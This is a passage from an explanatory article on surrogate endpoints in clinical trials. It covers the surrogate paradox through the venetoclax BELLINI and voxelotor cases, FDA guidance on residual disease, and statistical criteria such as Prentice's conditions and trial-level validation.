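| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 months | 11.5 months |
| Cancer responded to treatment | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Negative for residual disease | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Serious infections | 28.0% | 27.1% |
| Deaths | 41 (21.1%) | 11 (11.3%) |

The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was 0.63 for progression-free survival (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90) and 2.03 for death (1.04 to 3.94). The drug clearly delayed progression. The estimate for death is less precise, with an interval that only just excludes no effect but includes a death rate nearly four times as high.

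On March 6, 2019, the FDA barred new patients from BELLINI and suspended enrollment in the other myeloma trials of venetoclax. Genentech (2019) announced this on March 19 as a partial hold on the whole myeloma program. Patients who were benefiting could stay on the drug if they consented again, and the agency told people taking venetoclax for its approved uses to continue.

### How progression-free survival can improve while more patients die

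The surrogate paradox can affect progression-free survival even though, unlike a blood marker such as HDL cholesterol, it includes information about who has died. The invented figures below show how this can happen, with total deaths chosen to roughly match BELLINI's.

| Per 100 patients | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer grows first | 36 | 60 |
| Patient dies before the cancer grows | 12 | 4 |
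| **Events in progression-free survival** | **48** | **64** |
| Patient dies after the cancer has grown | 9 | 8 |
| **All deaths** | **21** | **12** |

The drug triples the number of deaths before progression, but it prevents 24 progressions, and progression-free survival counts a progression and a death equally. Deaths after progression are not counted, because each patient's follow-up for this measure ends when the cancer grows. If a drug makes patients more vulnerable later, or makes a returning cancer harder to treat, the measure will miss the resulting deaths after progression.

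The FDA's 2025 draft gives the measure as an example of an intermediate endpoint that can support accelerated approval. Its 2026 myeloma draft lists it, alongside overall survival, among the endpoints that directly measure clinical benefit and can confirm an earlier approval. Treating it as a clinical benefit has some justification, since a patient whose cancer stays under control may avoid symptoms and the next round of treatment. But a drug could win accelerated approval and have it confirmed without anyone showing that it lengthens life.

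Residual disease is closer to a pure marker, because patients cannot feel it and the measure does not include deaths. In BELLINI, 26 patients on venetoclax became negative for residual disease, compared with one on placebo. Those 26 may well have lived longer than the others, as such patients usually do. But most patients on venetoclax never became negative, and they were also exposed to the drug's harms.

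### What explains the deaths on venetoclax

The usual safety figures gave little warning. Severe side effects affected 86.5% of patients on venetoclax and 87.5% on placebo, and pneumonia affected 20.7% and 15.6%. Among patients on venetoclax who died of something other than progression, common causes of death were sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), pneumonia and cardiac arrest. Venetoclax may have made infections deadlier without making them much more frequent. *Multiple Myeloma*, a report on a 2020 cancer conference, lists neutropenia, a shortage of the white cells that fight bacteria, among the common severe side effects, and reports 14 deaths during or soon after treatment on venetoclax and one on placebo.

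The excess deaths on venetoclax came early. *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Patients with Multiple Myeloma* reports that by a median follow-up of 28.6 months, 64 patients on venetoclax and 24 on placebo had died. Subtracting the deaths counted at the first analysis leaves 23 new deaths among the 153 venetoclax patients still alive then, and 13 among the 86 on placebo, or 15% in each group. This rough calculation ignores patients who left the trial, and the frailest patients on venetoclax may already have died. The similar rates suggest that the drug's toxicity was worst near the start, and that a year of better cancer control had not yet reduced deaths.

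Benefit also differed between patients. About 12% of those in BELLINI had t(11;14), an exchange of material between chromosomes 11 and 14 that tends to make myeloma cells sensitive to venetoclax. After about four years of follow-up, median progression-free survival in these 35 patients was 36.8 months on venetoclax and 9.3 months on placebo (hazard ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients*, which gives these figures, also reports that the deaths on venetoclax occurred mainly in patients with low BCL-2 levels and no t(11;14).

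One explanation is that venetoclax exposed all patients to the same risk of fatal infection, but only those whose cancer depended on BCL-2 benefited enough to offset it. In the equation used for milrinone, e would be similar for all patients, while d × b would vary. Progression-free survival would then be a reasonable guide to overall survival for patients with t(11;14), but a bad one for the rest.

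The survival data are too sparse to establish that venetoclax reduces deaths in patients with t(11;14) myeloma. The hazard ratio for death was 0.61, but the confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 2.32, so the drug could have cut the death rate by 84% or more than doubled it. The FDA's 2025 draft warns that subgroup results "cannot be used to salvage a trial" that failed overall.

Another possible explanation is that part of the harm came through the cancer itself. *Exploring the current molecular landscape* reports that many of the fatal infections occurred while the cancer was progressing. Myeloma cells may respond to venetoclax by making more of another survival protein, MCL-1, which *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Patients with Multiple Myeloma* offers as a reason the drug sometimes fails. If the cancers that returned were harder to control, some of the harm came after progression,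 when progression-free survival no longer counts it. BELLINI's results are consistent with either explanation, or both.

### Voxelotor and hemoglobin

People with sickle cell disease inherit an altered form of hemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. When this hemoglobin releases its oxygen, its molecules can link into stiff fibers that bend the cells into a sickle shape. Sickled cells break down early, which causes anemia, and they block small blood vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain and gradually damages organs.

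Voxelotor binds to hemoglobin and makes it hold oxygen more tightly. This leaves less hemoglobin in the form that makes fibers, so fewer red cells break down and the hemoglobin level rises. Doctors hoped that a treatment acting so close to the cause of the disease would also reduce pain attacks and organ damage.

Voxelotor's approval rested on the HOPE trial, which assigned 274 patients aged 12 to 65 to one of two doses or a placebo. *Sickle Cell Disease in Children and Adolescents* and *Development of curative therapies for sickle cell disease* report its results.

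| HOPE trial | 1,500 mg | 900 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin up by more than 1 g/dl at 24 weeks | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Pain crises per patient per year | 2.77 | 2.76 | 3.19 |

Crises were about 13% less frequent on voxelotor than on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two doses had almost identical crisis rates, although the higher dose raised hemoglobin in many more patients. If the hemoglobin gain were preventing crises, the higher dose should have prevented more, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest difference.

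*Recent Advances in Sickle-Cell Disease Therapies* reports that, in longer follow-up, the patients whose hemoglobin rose above 10 g/dl had the fewest crises. They may have had milder disease to begin with, like the CAST patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress. The review also reports that leg ulcers, a common and slow-healing complication of sickle cell disease, improved in nearly all the voxelotor patients in HOPE who had them.

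The FDA granted voxelotor accelerated approval for patients aged 12 and over in November 2019 and extended it to children aged 4 to 11 in December 2021. Pfizer later tested the drug in patients with leg ulcers. *Drug development for sickle cell disease*, a 2026 review, reports that 8 of 88 patients died in the trial's open-label phase, when all patients knew they were taking voxelotor. This and other results led Pfizer to withdraw the drug worldwide in September 2024, recall existing stock and stop its trials. European regulators suspended the drug's use.

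Eight deaths among 88 patients is alarming, but like the early study of milrinone, this phase had no comparison group, and people with leg ulcers may be sicker than other sickle cell patients. *Rethinking Sickle Cell Disease as a Systemic Vasculopathy*, another 2026 review, concludes that voxelotor has not conclusively reduced pain crises or organ damage, and does not trace the safety concerns to a mechanism. The case for a surrogate paradox is therefore much weaker for voxelotor than for venetoclax, where a randomized comparison showed the harm.

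One reason more hemoglobin might not help patients on voxelotor is that the drug makes hemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly, so it releases less to the tissues. If a patient's level rose from 8.5 to 9.6 g/dl, about the average gain in HOPE, but each gram released 11% less oxygen, the tissues would receive no more than before. The test would measure the amount of hemoglobin but not the change in its quality, as with bone density on fluoride. This could explain a lack of benefit, but explaining deaths would require a further step, such as already damaged organs receiving too little oxygen.

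Results for a newer drug, etavopivat, complicate that account. It activates an enzyme in red blood cells and so lowers 2,3-DPG, a molecule that helps hemoglobin release oxygen, so it too should make hemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly. Hillenbrand (2026), in *Etavopivat Submitted to FDA After 27% VOC Reduction*, reports a hemoglobin response in 48.7% of patients on the drug and 7.2% on placebo, almost the same as for voxelotor, and 27% fewer pain crises. The two drugs may therefore differ in their effect on patients despite having nearly equal effects on the marker, but HOPE's estimate for crises was so imprecise that the true effects could also be similar.

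### What the FDA has changed

In April 2024 the FDA's panel of outside cancer experts voted unanimously that residual disease was acceptable as an endpoint for accelerated approval in myeloma. By then several groups, including the FDA, had pooled trials to compare residual disease with later progression and survival. Because BELLINI had shown that residual disease could improve while deaths increased, the FDA attached safeguards.

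In its January 2026 draft guidance, the FDA prefers randomized trials, in part because they allow a proper comparison of safety. It asks companies to finish enrolling patients before they analyze residual disease, and suggests checking survival for signs of harm at the same time. Confirmatory trials should generally be under way before approval, and a company may use one trial for both approval and confirmation by continuing to follow the same patients. The FDA limits the use of residual disease as an endpoint, finding too little evidence for early "smoldering" myeloma or for maintenance treatment. It also notes that the pooled analyses left out CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells.

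The agency's 2025 draft, which applies to cancer trials generally, notes that in several drug programs the results on early measures of efficacy, including residual disease and progression-free survival, conflicted with those on overall survival, and that toxicity had sometimes outweighed the drug's effect on the tumor. It recommends that every randomized cancer trial assess survival, and that companies decide in advance how large an increase in deaths the trial must rule out.

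Ruling out harm takes many deaths. A standard approximation for the number a trial needs, if it is to have an 80% chance of detecting a given change in risk, is

deaths needed = 7.85 ÷ (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²),

where p is the share of patients assigned to the drug, HR is the true hazard ratio for death and ln is the natural logarithm. For a drug that doubles the risk, the answer is about 65 deaths if the groups are equal in size and 74 if two thirds of patients receive the drug, as in BELLINI. BELLINI had recorded 52 deaths when the FDA analyzed it. For a drug that raises the risk by 30%, a trial with equal groups needs about 460.

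A survival check nine or twelve months into a trial of BELLINI's size would therefore have detected venetoclax's harm only by luck. The 2025 draft guidance states that early survival data are very uncertain and advises caution about unequal groups. Bishal Gyawali of Queen's University, quoted in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, objected that treating survival as a safety endpoint means checking that patients do not die sooner, which is a weaker requirement than showing that they live longer.

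Neither document is binding. In July 2026, FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents* still listed both as drafts, along with two others on accelerated approval and confirmatory trials.

The FDA has nonetheless begun to act on the new endpoint. On August 13, 2026, it granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, a myeloma drug, as part of a three-drug combination (FDA (2026)). The manufacturer, Bristol Myers Squibb, calls this the first approval in relapsed myeloma based on complete responses with no detectable residual disease. After a median of 16 months, 41% of 207 patients on the new combination had such a response, compared with 21% of 213 on the comparison treatment. Results for progression-free survival, the trial's other main outcome, were still pending (Liu (2026), *BMS bags first FDA approval for CELMoD franchise*).

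The company also reports infections in 78.9% of patients on the combination and warns that some can be fatal. BELLINI showed that infection rates alone are a poor guide to deaths, so the survival results will matter more. A clinician interviewed by AJMC (2026) said that what the responses mean for survival will depend on how long they last rather than how many patients have them.

### For and against approving drugs on markers

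The argument for surrogate markers is strongest in myeloma. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live 7 to 10 years, so a trial that measures survival could take a decade and end up comparing the drug with treatments that doctors no longer use. Response rates have become less useful too. They exceed 90% in newly diagnosed patients, so according to the FDA, showing a difference might take an infeasibly large trial. The agency credits accelerated approval based on response rates with bringing new myeloma drugs to patients sooner. More than 20 have been approved since 2003, and together with better supportive care they have greatly improved outcomes.

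Small early trials can mislead even when they measure clinical outcomes that patients feel, rather than surrogates. Regulators approved crizanlizumab, another sickle cell drug, after a mid-stage trial suggested that it reduced pain crises, but a larger trial then found no significant difference from placebo. *Drug development for sickle cell disease* describes both results.

But early access means that patients take a drug before anyone knows whether it helps them. Voxelotor was on the market for almost five years, and for nearly three of them doctors could prescribe it to young children. Regulators also face pressure to use a marker more widely once they accept it. Some of the companies and groups that commented on the residual disease draft asked the FDA to extend it to other blood cancers, according to RAPS, although the evidence behind the draft comes from myeloma.

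The time a marker saves also varies by disease. Patients in HOPE's placebo group had about three pain crises a year, so a trial can compare crises within a year, as HOPE and the etavopivat trial both did. Organ damage and death take far longer to measure, but measuring hemoglobin instead of crises saves much less time than measuring residual disease instead of myeloma deaths. Agios Pharmaceuticals has nevertheless applied for accelerated approval of another sickle cell drug, mitapivat. The FDA has postponed its decision from November 1, 2026, to February 1, 2027, while it reviews updated safety data, as Brooks (2026) reports in *Mitapivat PDUFA Date for Sickle Cell Disease Extended to February 2027*.

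## How a marker is tested before it replaces an outcome

Before the FDA accepted hip density in osteoporosis and residual disease in myeloma as surrogate endpoints, researchers pooled many randomized trials for each marker. They needed that much evidence because a correlation between patients' marker values and their outcomes, even a perfect one, is weak evidence of what happens to outcomes when a drug changes the marker.

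### A perfect correlate that gives the wrong answer

Suppose a blood test gives each patient a score, and patients on placebo live exactly that many years. The drug raises the average score, but each treated patient lives three years less than their score.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 7 |
| Years each patient lives | score | score − 3 |
| Average survival | 5 years | 4 years |

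Within each group, score and survival are perfectly correlated. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the drug works, but it shortens life by a year on average. In the equation used for milrinone, d is 2 points, b is one year per point and e is −3 years, so the total is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 year.

Baker and Kramer (2003) argued in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that even a marker that correlates perfectly with an outcome can mislead. They worried that readers of Fleming and DeMets might think only weak correlations mislead. Their example is a graph with one straight line relating marker to outcome in treated patients and another in untreated patients. If the lines differ enough, the marker and the outcome can move in opposite directions.

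They also explain how two such lines could arise. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, and a few turn into cancer. Suppose 40 of every 100 untreated people have adenomas, but only 4 of those 40 have the dangerous kind. A drug that cleared harmless adenomas in 10 people would cut the number of people with adenomas to 30 and prevent no cancers. If it also raised the number with dangerous ones from 4 to 5, fewer people would have adenomas but more would get cancer.

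Baker and Kramer thought something similar might have happened in the finasteride trial. The drug reduced the number of prostate cancers, but a larger share of the remaining cancers were high-grade, which are more likely to kill. The lower number of cancers therefore could not show that finasteride saved lives, though the larger share of high-grade cancers doesn't show that it caused deaths.

The dialysis trial described earlier, in which a higher hematocrit went with fewer deaths within each group, resembles the blood-test example. *Biomarkers and Replacement Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a set of lecture slides by Fleming (2023), reports 195 deaths among 618 patients on the higher dose and 160 among 615 on the standard dose. The relative risk of death or a heart attack was 1.30, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.79. These figures do not firmly establish harm, but they rule out a reduction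 close to the roughly 30% expected from the correlation within each group.

### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, give his definition. A marker is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment changes the marker is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four conditions:

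1. The treatment changes the marker.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The marker predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same marker value, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

If S is the marker, T the outcome and Z the treatment, the last condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Under this test, once a researcher knows a patient's marker value, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the outcome. The two lines on Baker and Kramer's graph coincide when this holds.

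The blood-test example meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Of two patients with a score of 6, the one on placebo lives 6 years and the one on the drug lives 3. If the fourth condition had held, treated patients would have lived 7 years on average, as expected from their scores.

The fourth condition is difficult to establish because it requires a difference to be absent, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Some statisticians have therefore tried to measure the share of the treatment's effect that the marker explains, by comparing the effect before and after adjusting for the marker. In the example, the effect is −1 year before adjustment and −3 years after, so the share explained is 1 − (−3 ÷ −1) = −200%, which is meaningless as a share. Buyse, Saad and colleagues write in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) that this share has proven hard to estimate, and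 that the methods for estimating it rely on untestable assumptions.

A marker can also pass by coincidence. Suppose the score reflects general health but has no effect on survival, and patients healthy enough to score one point higher live one year longer. A drug raises the score by 2 points and, by a separate route, adds 2 years of life. Treated and untreated patients fall on the same line, so all four conditions hold. Another drug that raises the score by 2 points without the separate benefit would not lengthen life. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* attributes this weakness to causes that the marker and the outcome share, which Prentice's model leaves out.

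*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. To check whether a marker meets it, researchers need outcomes for the treatment they are studying, and once they have those, they don't need the marker. Meeting the standard is therefore useful only if the result also holds in the next trial.

### A surrogate paradox with no off-target effect

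In the blood-test example, the drug caused harm through a pathway that did not involve the marker. The surrogate paradox can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker.

Suppose 30% of patients are type A and survive only if their marker is low. It is low without treatment, but the treatment makes it high. The other 70% are type B and survive only if their marker is high. The treatment does not change their marker, which is high in half of them.

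| Per 100 patients | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Type A with a high marker | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Type A who survive | 30 | 0 |
| Type B with a high marker | 35 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Type B who survive | 35 | 35 |
| **All with a high marker** | **35** | **65** |
| **All who survive** | **65** | **35** |

The treatment raises the share of patients with a high marker from 35% to 65%, and survival falls from 65% to 35%. Yet a high marker is good for patients on average. If doctors could set everyone's marker high, 70% of patients (all those of type B) would survive, compared with 30% (all those of type A) if they set everyone's marker low.

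A researcher would not see a problem in the correlations either, because patients with a high marker do better in both the treated and untreated groups. Among untreated patients, everyone with a high marker survives, compared with 46% of those with a low marker. Among treated patients, 54% of those with a high marker survive, and none of those with a low marker do.

Prentice's fourth condition fails, because patients with a high marker survive 100% of the time without treatment and 54% of the time with it. Survival differs because the two groups contain different people. Without treatment, the patients with high markers are all type B, while with treatment almost half are type A. A researcher who saw only the survival rates would probably mistake the difference for an off-target effect. Comparing patients who happen to have the same marker value is not the same as setting their marker to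 that value in an experiment.

Some statisticians have tried to avoid this problem by asking what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed one such method in 2002, which Weir and Taylor describe. It requires that the treatment have no effect on the outcome in patients whose marker it does not change. The example meets this requirement, because the treatment changes neither the marker nor the survival of type B patients, but it still kills 30 patients in every 100. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a marker can meet this requirement and still produce the paradox.

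### Consistent surrogates

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox must have at least one of three sources.

- **A direct effect.** The treatment harms patients by a route that does not pass through the marker, as in the blood-test example and probably with torcetrapib.
- **Confounding.** The marker and the outcome share a cause, so their correlation misrepresents what the marker does. If healthier people tend to have higher markers, for instance, the marker can look protective even if raising it is slightly harmful.
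- **Non-transitivity.** The treatment raises the marker in some patients, and a higher marker helps others. In the example of the two types, the treatment changes the marker only in type A patients, who need it to stay low.

Patient type affects both the marker and survival in that example, so there is also confounding, but removing it would not remove the paradox. The 40-point gain from setting everyone's marker high is a causal effect, and it still gives the wrong prediction.

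*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier definition by Hua Chen and colleagues of a "consistent surrogate", a marker that avoids the paradox. A marker is consistent if the sign of the treatment's effect on the marker, multiplied by the sign of the marker's effect on the outcome, gives the sign of the treatment's effect on the outcome. In the example, the first two signs are positive and the third is negative, so the marker is not consistent.

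VanderWeele gave conditions that guarantee consistency. Researchers first divide patients into groups according to every factor that affects both the marker and the outcome. Within each group:

1. The treatment must not lower the marker. For any given value, treated patients must be at least as likely to exceed it as untreated patients.
2. For patients on the same treatment, a higher marker must not worsen the outcome.
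3. For patients with the same marker value, the treatment must not worsen the outcome.

If all three conditions hold, the treatment cannot make the average outcome worse. In each group, the treatment can only raise the marker, a higher marker can only help, and the treatment's other effects can only help. Since no group does worse on average, neither does the whole population. The blood-test example breaks the third condition, and the two-type example breaks the second, because a higher marker kills type A patients.

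These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a marker that does not meet one of them may still predict correctly. The greater problem is that researchers may not know all the factors that affect both the marker and the outcome. Randomization does not solve this because it assigns patients to treatments, not to marker levels.

Knowing that the marker helps patients on average is also not enough to rule out harm from the treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox* shows that the average benefit must exceed some threshold above zero. In the two-type example, the treatment changes the marker in 30 patients out of 100. If the other 70 all benefit from a high marker, they alone contribute 70 percentage points to the average effect. A researcher who doesn't know which patients benefit can therefore rule out harm only if the average effect is at least 70 points. The effect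 in the example is 40, so the treatment could kill all 30 patients whose marker it changes. Few real markers have an effect close to 70 points.

Margueritte and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use data to estimate most of the published criteria for judging surrogates. Many of these criteria depend on how a treatment's effect on a person's marker relates to its effect on that person's outcome. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so even infinitely many randomized trials would not reveal this relationship.

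Statisticians have responded by making weaker claims. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), one group has calculated limits on the share of patients in whom an improved marker could hide harm. Another has studied how far the assumptions linking an old study to a new one can fail before the surrogate paradox appears, in which a treatment improves the marker but worsens the outcome. But any method that uses an old study to interpret a new one must assume that something stays the same between them. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) calls its own assumptions of this kind "strong" and "untestable".

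### Comparing effects across trials

Trial-level validation avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require knowing how the marker works. It treats each randomized trial as a single data point. Researchers collect trials of comparable treatments, fit a line that predicts a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the marker, and use R² to measure how closely the trials follow the line. SABRE applied this method to bone density. Buyse and colleagues distinguish it from individual-level association, in which patients with better marker values have better outcomes. Researchers can check that association in any series of patients.

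An R² of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the marker exactly predicts its effect on the outcome, and an R² of 0 means that it has no predictive value. Each effect comes from a randomized comparison, so differences between healthier and sicker patients do not bias it. A high R² shows that, for treatments like those in the analysis, the effect on the marker has predicted the effect on the outcome, but it does not prove that the marker causes the outcome.

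The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in the marker that predicts a real benefit, depends on how widely trial results scatter around the line relating the marker to the outcome. Suppose each month that a cancer drug delays tumor growth adds half a month of survival, and trial results scatter around this line with a standard deviation of one month. About 95% of trials will then fall within two months of the prediction, so the predicted survival gain must be at least two months before researchers can be confident of any gain. This requires a delay in tumor growth of about four months. If the scatter were half as large, a delay of two months would be enough. The real threshold is higher than this calculation suggests because the line itself is uncertain, especially when there are few trials.

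The threshold is more practical than R² for judging a particular drug. A marker with a modest R² may still be useful if the drug moves it a long way, but even a high R² may not be enough if the drug barely moves it. Weir and Taylor report that some agencies have proposed fixed cutoffs for R², but they think the right cutoff also depends on context. Guidance for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what the health service should pay for, warns against relying on patient-level association alone.

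Buyse and colleagues compare two markers in early breast cancer. One is pathological complete response, which means that drug treatment before surgery leaves no detectable cancer. The other is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, in patients who take drugs for HER2-positive cancer after surgery.

| | Complete response | Disease-free survival |
|---|---|---|
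| Trials and patients | 12 trials, 11,955 patients | 8 trials, 21,480 patients |
| Outcome it should predict | Event-free survival | Overall survival |
| Individual-level association | Hazard ratio 0.44 | Correlation 0.90 |
| Trial-level R² (95% interval) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |

Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events, such as the cancer's return, of other patients. But treatments that produced more complete responses were hardly better at preventing those events. Critics objected that there were only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments in patients with several types of breast cancer. This is a reason to doubt that complete response is useless in every type, but it does not justify relying on the association among individual patients instead, as some critics did.

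Disease-free survival did much better, although the researchers excluded one outlying trial from the analysis. Using it would also save a lot of time, because about 20% of these patients had a recurrence or died within 6 years, while it took 13 years for 20% to die.

The FDA accepts complete response as a basis for accelerated approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position ambiguous, because nobody has demonstrated trial-level surrogacy, but they consider it clinically tenable. Confirmatory trials do not always show whether a drug prolongs survival. Fleming cites an analysis of 93 cancer approvals between 1992 and 2017 for which the agency required a confirmatory trial. The trial established an effect on overall survival in 19 cases, showed an improvement in a different surrogate in 20, and only confirmed the effect on the original surrogate in 19.

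Blood pressure is one of the few markers with much stronger support. Fleming cites randomized trials of five classes of drug, including beta-blockers, diuretics and calcium channel blockers, in more than 500,000 patients. The drugs' effects on blood pressure predicted their effects on strokes, heart attacks, heart failure, cardiovascular disease and deaths, each considered separately. As with LDL, the variety of drugs matters as much as the number of patients.

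### Why the two tests can disagree

Prentice's test concerns patients within a trial, while trial-level validation concerns differences between trials, so a marker can pass one and fail the other. In the blood-test example, a marker that fails Prentice's test could still be useful. Suppose every drug in a class shortens life by three years but adds back one year for each point by which it raises the score. A drug that raises the score by 2 points then shortens life by a year overall, and one that raises it by 5 points lengthens life by two years. The effect on the score predicts the effect on survival perfectly, so R² is 1, but the marker fails Prentice's fourth condition in every trial. Researchers could still use the score if they knew that it must rise by more than 3 points for patients to benefit.

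Buyse and colleagues add that the prediction can fail if a treatment's harm grows with its benefit. If each extra point on the score also brought another year's worth of toxicity, raising the score would not help patients.

The reverse is also possible. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which applies the same method to tests of AI systems, Schultzberg (2026) proves that neither kind of validity implies the other. His proof for this direction uses trials like the four below.

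| Trial | Drug's effect on the marker | Effect of each marker point on the outcome | Drug's effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +½ | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −½ | −1 |

A marker can meet all of Prentice's conditions in every trial, with each drug's whole effect passing through it, and still have a trial-level R² of zero. This can happen when a one-point rise in the marker affects patients differently depending on the drug, so that a drug that raises the marker by 1 or 2 points is as likely to harm patients as to help them. Fluoride probably changed the benefit of a given gain in bone density in this way, since the gain protected patients less when the new bone was brittle.

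Doctors can also weaken the relation between a marker and the outcome across trials by acting on the marker, even if it is a perfect surrogate. If patients without a complete response receive stronger treatment after surgery, some of them will catch up with the others. A drug that produces fewer complete responses may then lead to the same survival as one that produces more. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important explanation for disagreement between the patient-level and trial-level relations, and think it may be especially strong for markers that doctors measure repeatedly, such as residual disease.

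A marker that passes the test in one decade can predict the outcome much less well in the next, as happened with progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. In 10 trials with 1,744 patients, run when few treatments were available after progression, the trial-level R² between progression-free and overall survival was 0.98 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.00). A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). Buyse and colleagues suggest that the relation weakened because the number of effective later treatments grew. This explanation is likely but not proven, because the trials also differed in the drugs they tested.

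R² also depends on which trials researchers include. Chance variation in small trials lowers it. If half of the variation in the measured outcome effects is sampling noise, a true R² of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Combining different classes of drug can raise R². Schultzberg gives an example with two classes, and within each, the effect on the marker is unrelated to the effect on the outcome. One class has much larger effects on both, so the combined data form two clusters, and a line fitted through them has an R² of 0.81. The line correctly predicts which class is better, but not which drug within a class is better.

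### Drugs with a new mechanism

A trial-level relation describes treatments already tested. Buyse and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a drug with a new mechanism, because the drug's effects through the marker and outside it may both differ from those of earlier drugs. A narrow interval around R² does not show that the relation will hold for the new drug, since it measures uncertainty about the earlier ones.

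Hormone replacement therapy with estrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol, but a large randomized trial in 2002 found that it increased cardiac events. Many doctors had assumed that it would protect women's hearts after menopause, because statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Baker and Kramer suggest that the hormones did harm by making blood more likely to clot in the arteries of the heart. Testing cholesterol as a marker in more statin trials would not have revealed this risk.

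A marker can mislead even when two vaccines aim to prevent the same disease in the same way. Fleming describes a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines with 10,000 participants. One vaccine produced higher levels of the two antibodies used as the marker, but it was 58% effective, compared with 85% for its competitor. Vaccines can contain other components that provoke a useful immune response, and neither antibody measures that response.

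A marker can also miss a real benefit. Cancer immunotherapies may control tumors over the long term without much early shrinkage or delay in growth, so Fleming warns that short-term tumor measurements can fail to capture their effect on survival. A company that relied on those measurements might abandon a drug that works.

For these reasons Fleming rejects a generic surrogate for a disease. He argues that researchers must justify a marker for each setting, using both pooled trials and an understanding of the disease and of the drug's intended and unintended actions. Understanding the drug is especially important when its mechanism is new, because there are no pooled trials of its class. This knowledge can come from laboratory work, such as tests of bone strength in animals, or from early trials that measure more than the chosen marker. Mendelian randomization can help show whether the marker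 itself affects the outcome, but not whether a new drug has other effects.

Trial-level methods also need many trials. Baker and Kramer wrote that researchers seldom have enough data to use these methods routinely, and that the predictions can be very uncertain. To validate a marker for a class of drugs, companies must first run many trials that measure the outcome itself, and those trials already show whether the class works. The marker therefore saves the most time for later drugs in a well-understood class, but the first drug of a new class, for which there is least evidence, still needs an outcome trial.

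## Whether the markers were invalid or the treatments broke them

Trialists can reuse a marker that one treatment broke, within limits, but should drop one that was never valid. Three questions help to tell these diagnoses apart:

1. Did the marker predict the outcome in people who had not taken the drug?
2. When something else moved the marker, such as an inherited variant or a different drug, did the outcome move with it?
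3. Did the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the marker?

| Marker and treatment | Predicted the outcome without the drug? | Did the outcome follow when something else moved the marker? | Harm that bypassed the marker? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDL; niacin and later CETP inhibitors | Yes | No, for genes and for several kinds of drug | Some with niacin | Never a valid target: high for the amount of HDL, low for its function |
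| HDL and LDL; torcetrapib | Yes | Yes for LDL, no for HDL | Probably, through blood pressure and aldosterone | Deaths were off-target harm: fairly high |
| Bone density; fluoride | Yes | Yes, for several classes of drug | Hard to separate from the density gain | Valid marker that one treatment broke: high |
| Extra heartbeats; encainide and flecainide | Yes | Unclear | Probably, through slowed conduction | Off-target harm: fairly high. Validity of the target: disputed |
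| Cardiac output; milrinone | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | None yet |
| Residual disease; venetoclax | Yes | Probably, in pooled trials of other drugs | Probably, through fatal infections | Off-target harm in most patients: moderate |
| Hemoglobin; voxelotor | Probably | Possibly, with etavopivat | Unknown | None yet |

Nearly every marker predicted the outcome, because researchers chose the markers for that reason. The verdicts therefore depend on the other two questions, especially whether anyone has changed the marker in a different way.

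### What supports the verdicts

The drugs and the endothelial lipase variant showed that raising HDL does little, and variants that lower it also suggest that HDL levels have little effect on heart disease. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes people in three Danish studies with a faulty copy of ABCA1, a gene the body needs to make HDL. They had low HDL but no more heart disease than other people. The same was true of people with a fairly common variant of another gene, LCAT. *HDL Function across the Lifespan* describes carriers of the apoA-I Milano variant, who have low HDL and less cardiovascular disease, apparently because their HDL particles work unusually well.

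That last example is also one reason the table's confidence about HDL's function is lower. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* goes further and calls the genetic evidence on HDL inconclusive. That is fair on whether HDL has any effect at all, since the confidence intervals leave room for a small one, but it is too cautious about the claim that mattered to drug companies, that raising HDL would prevent a large share of heart attacks.

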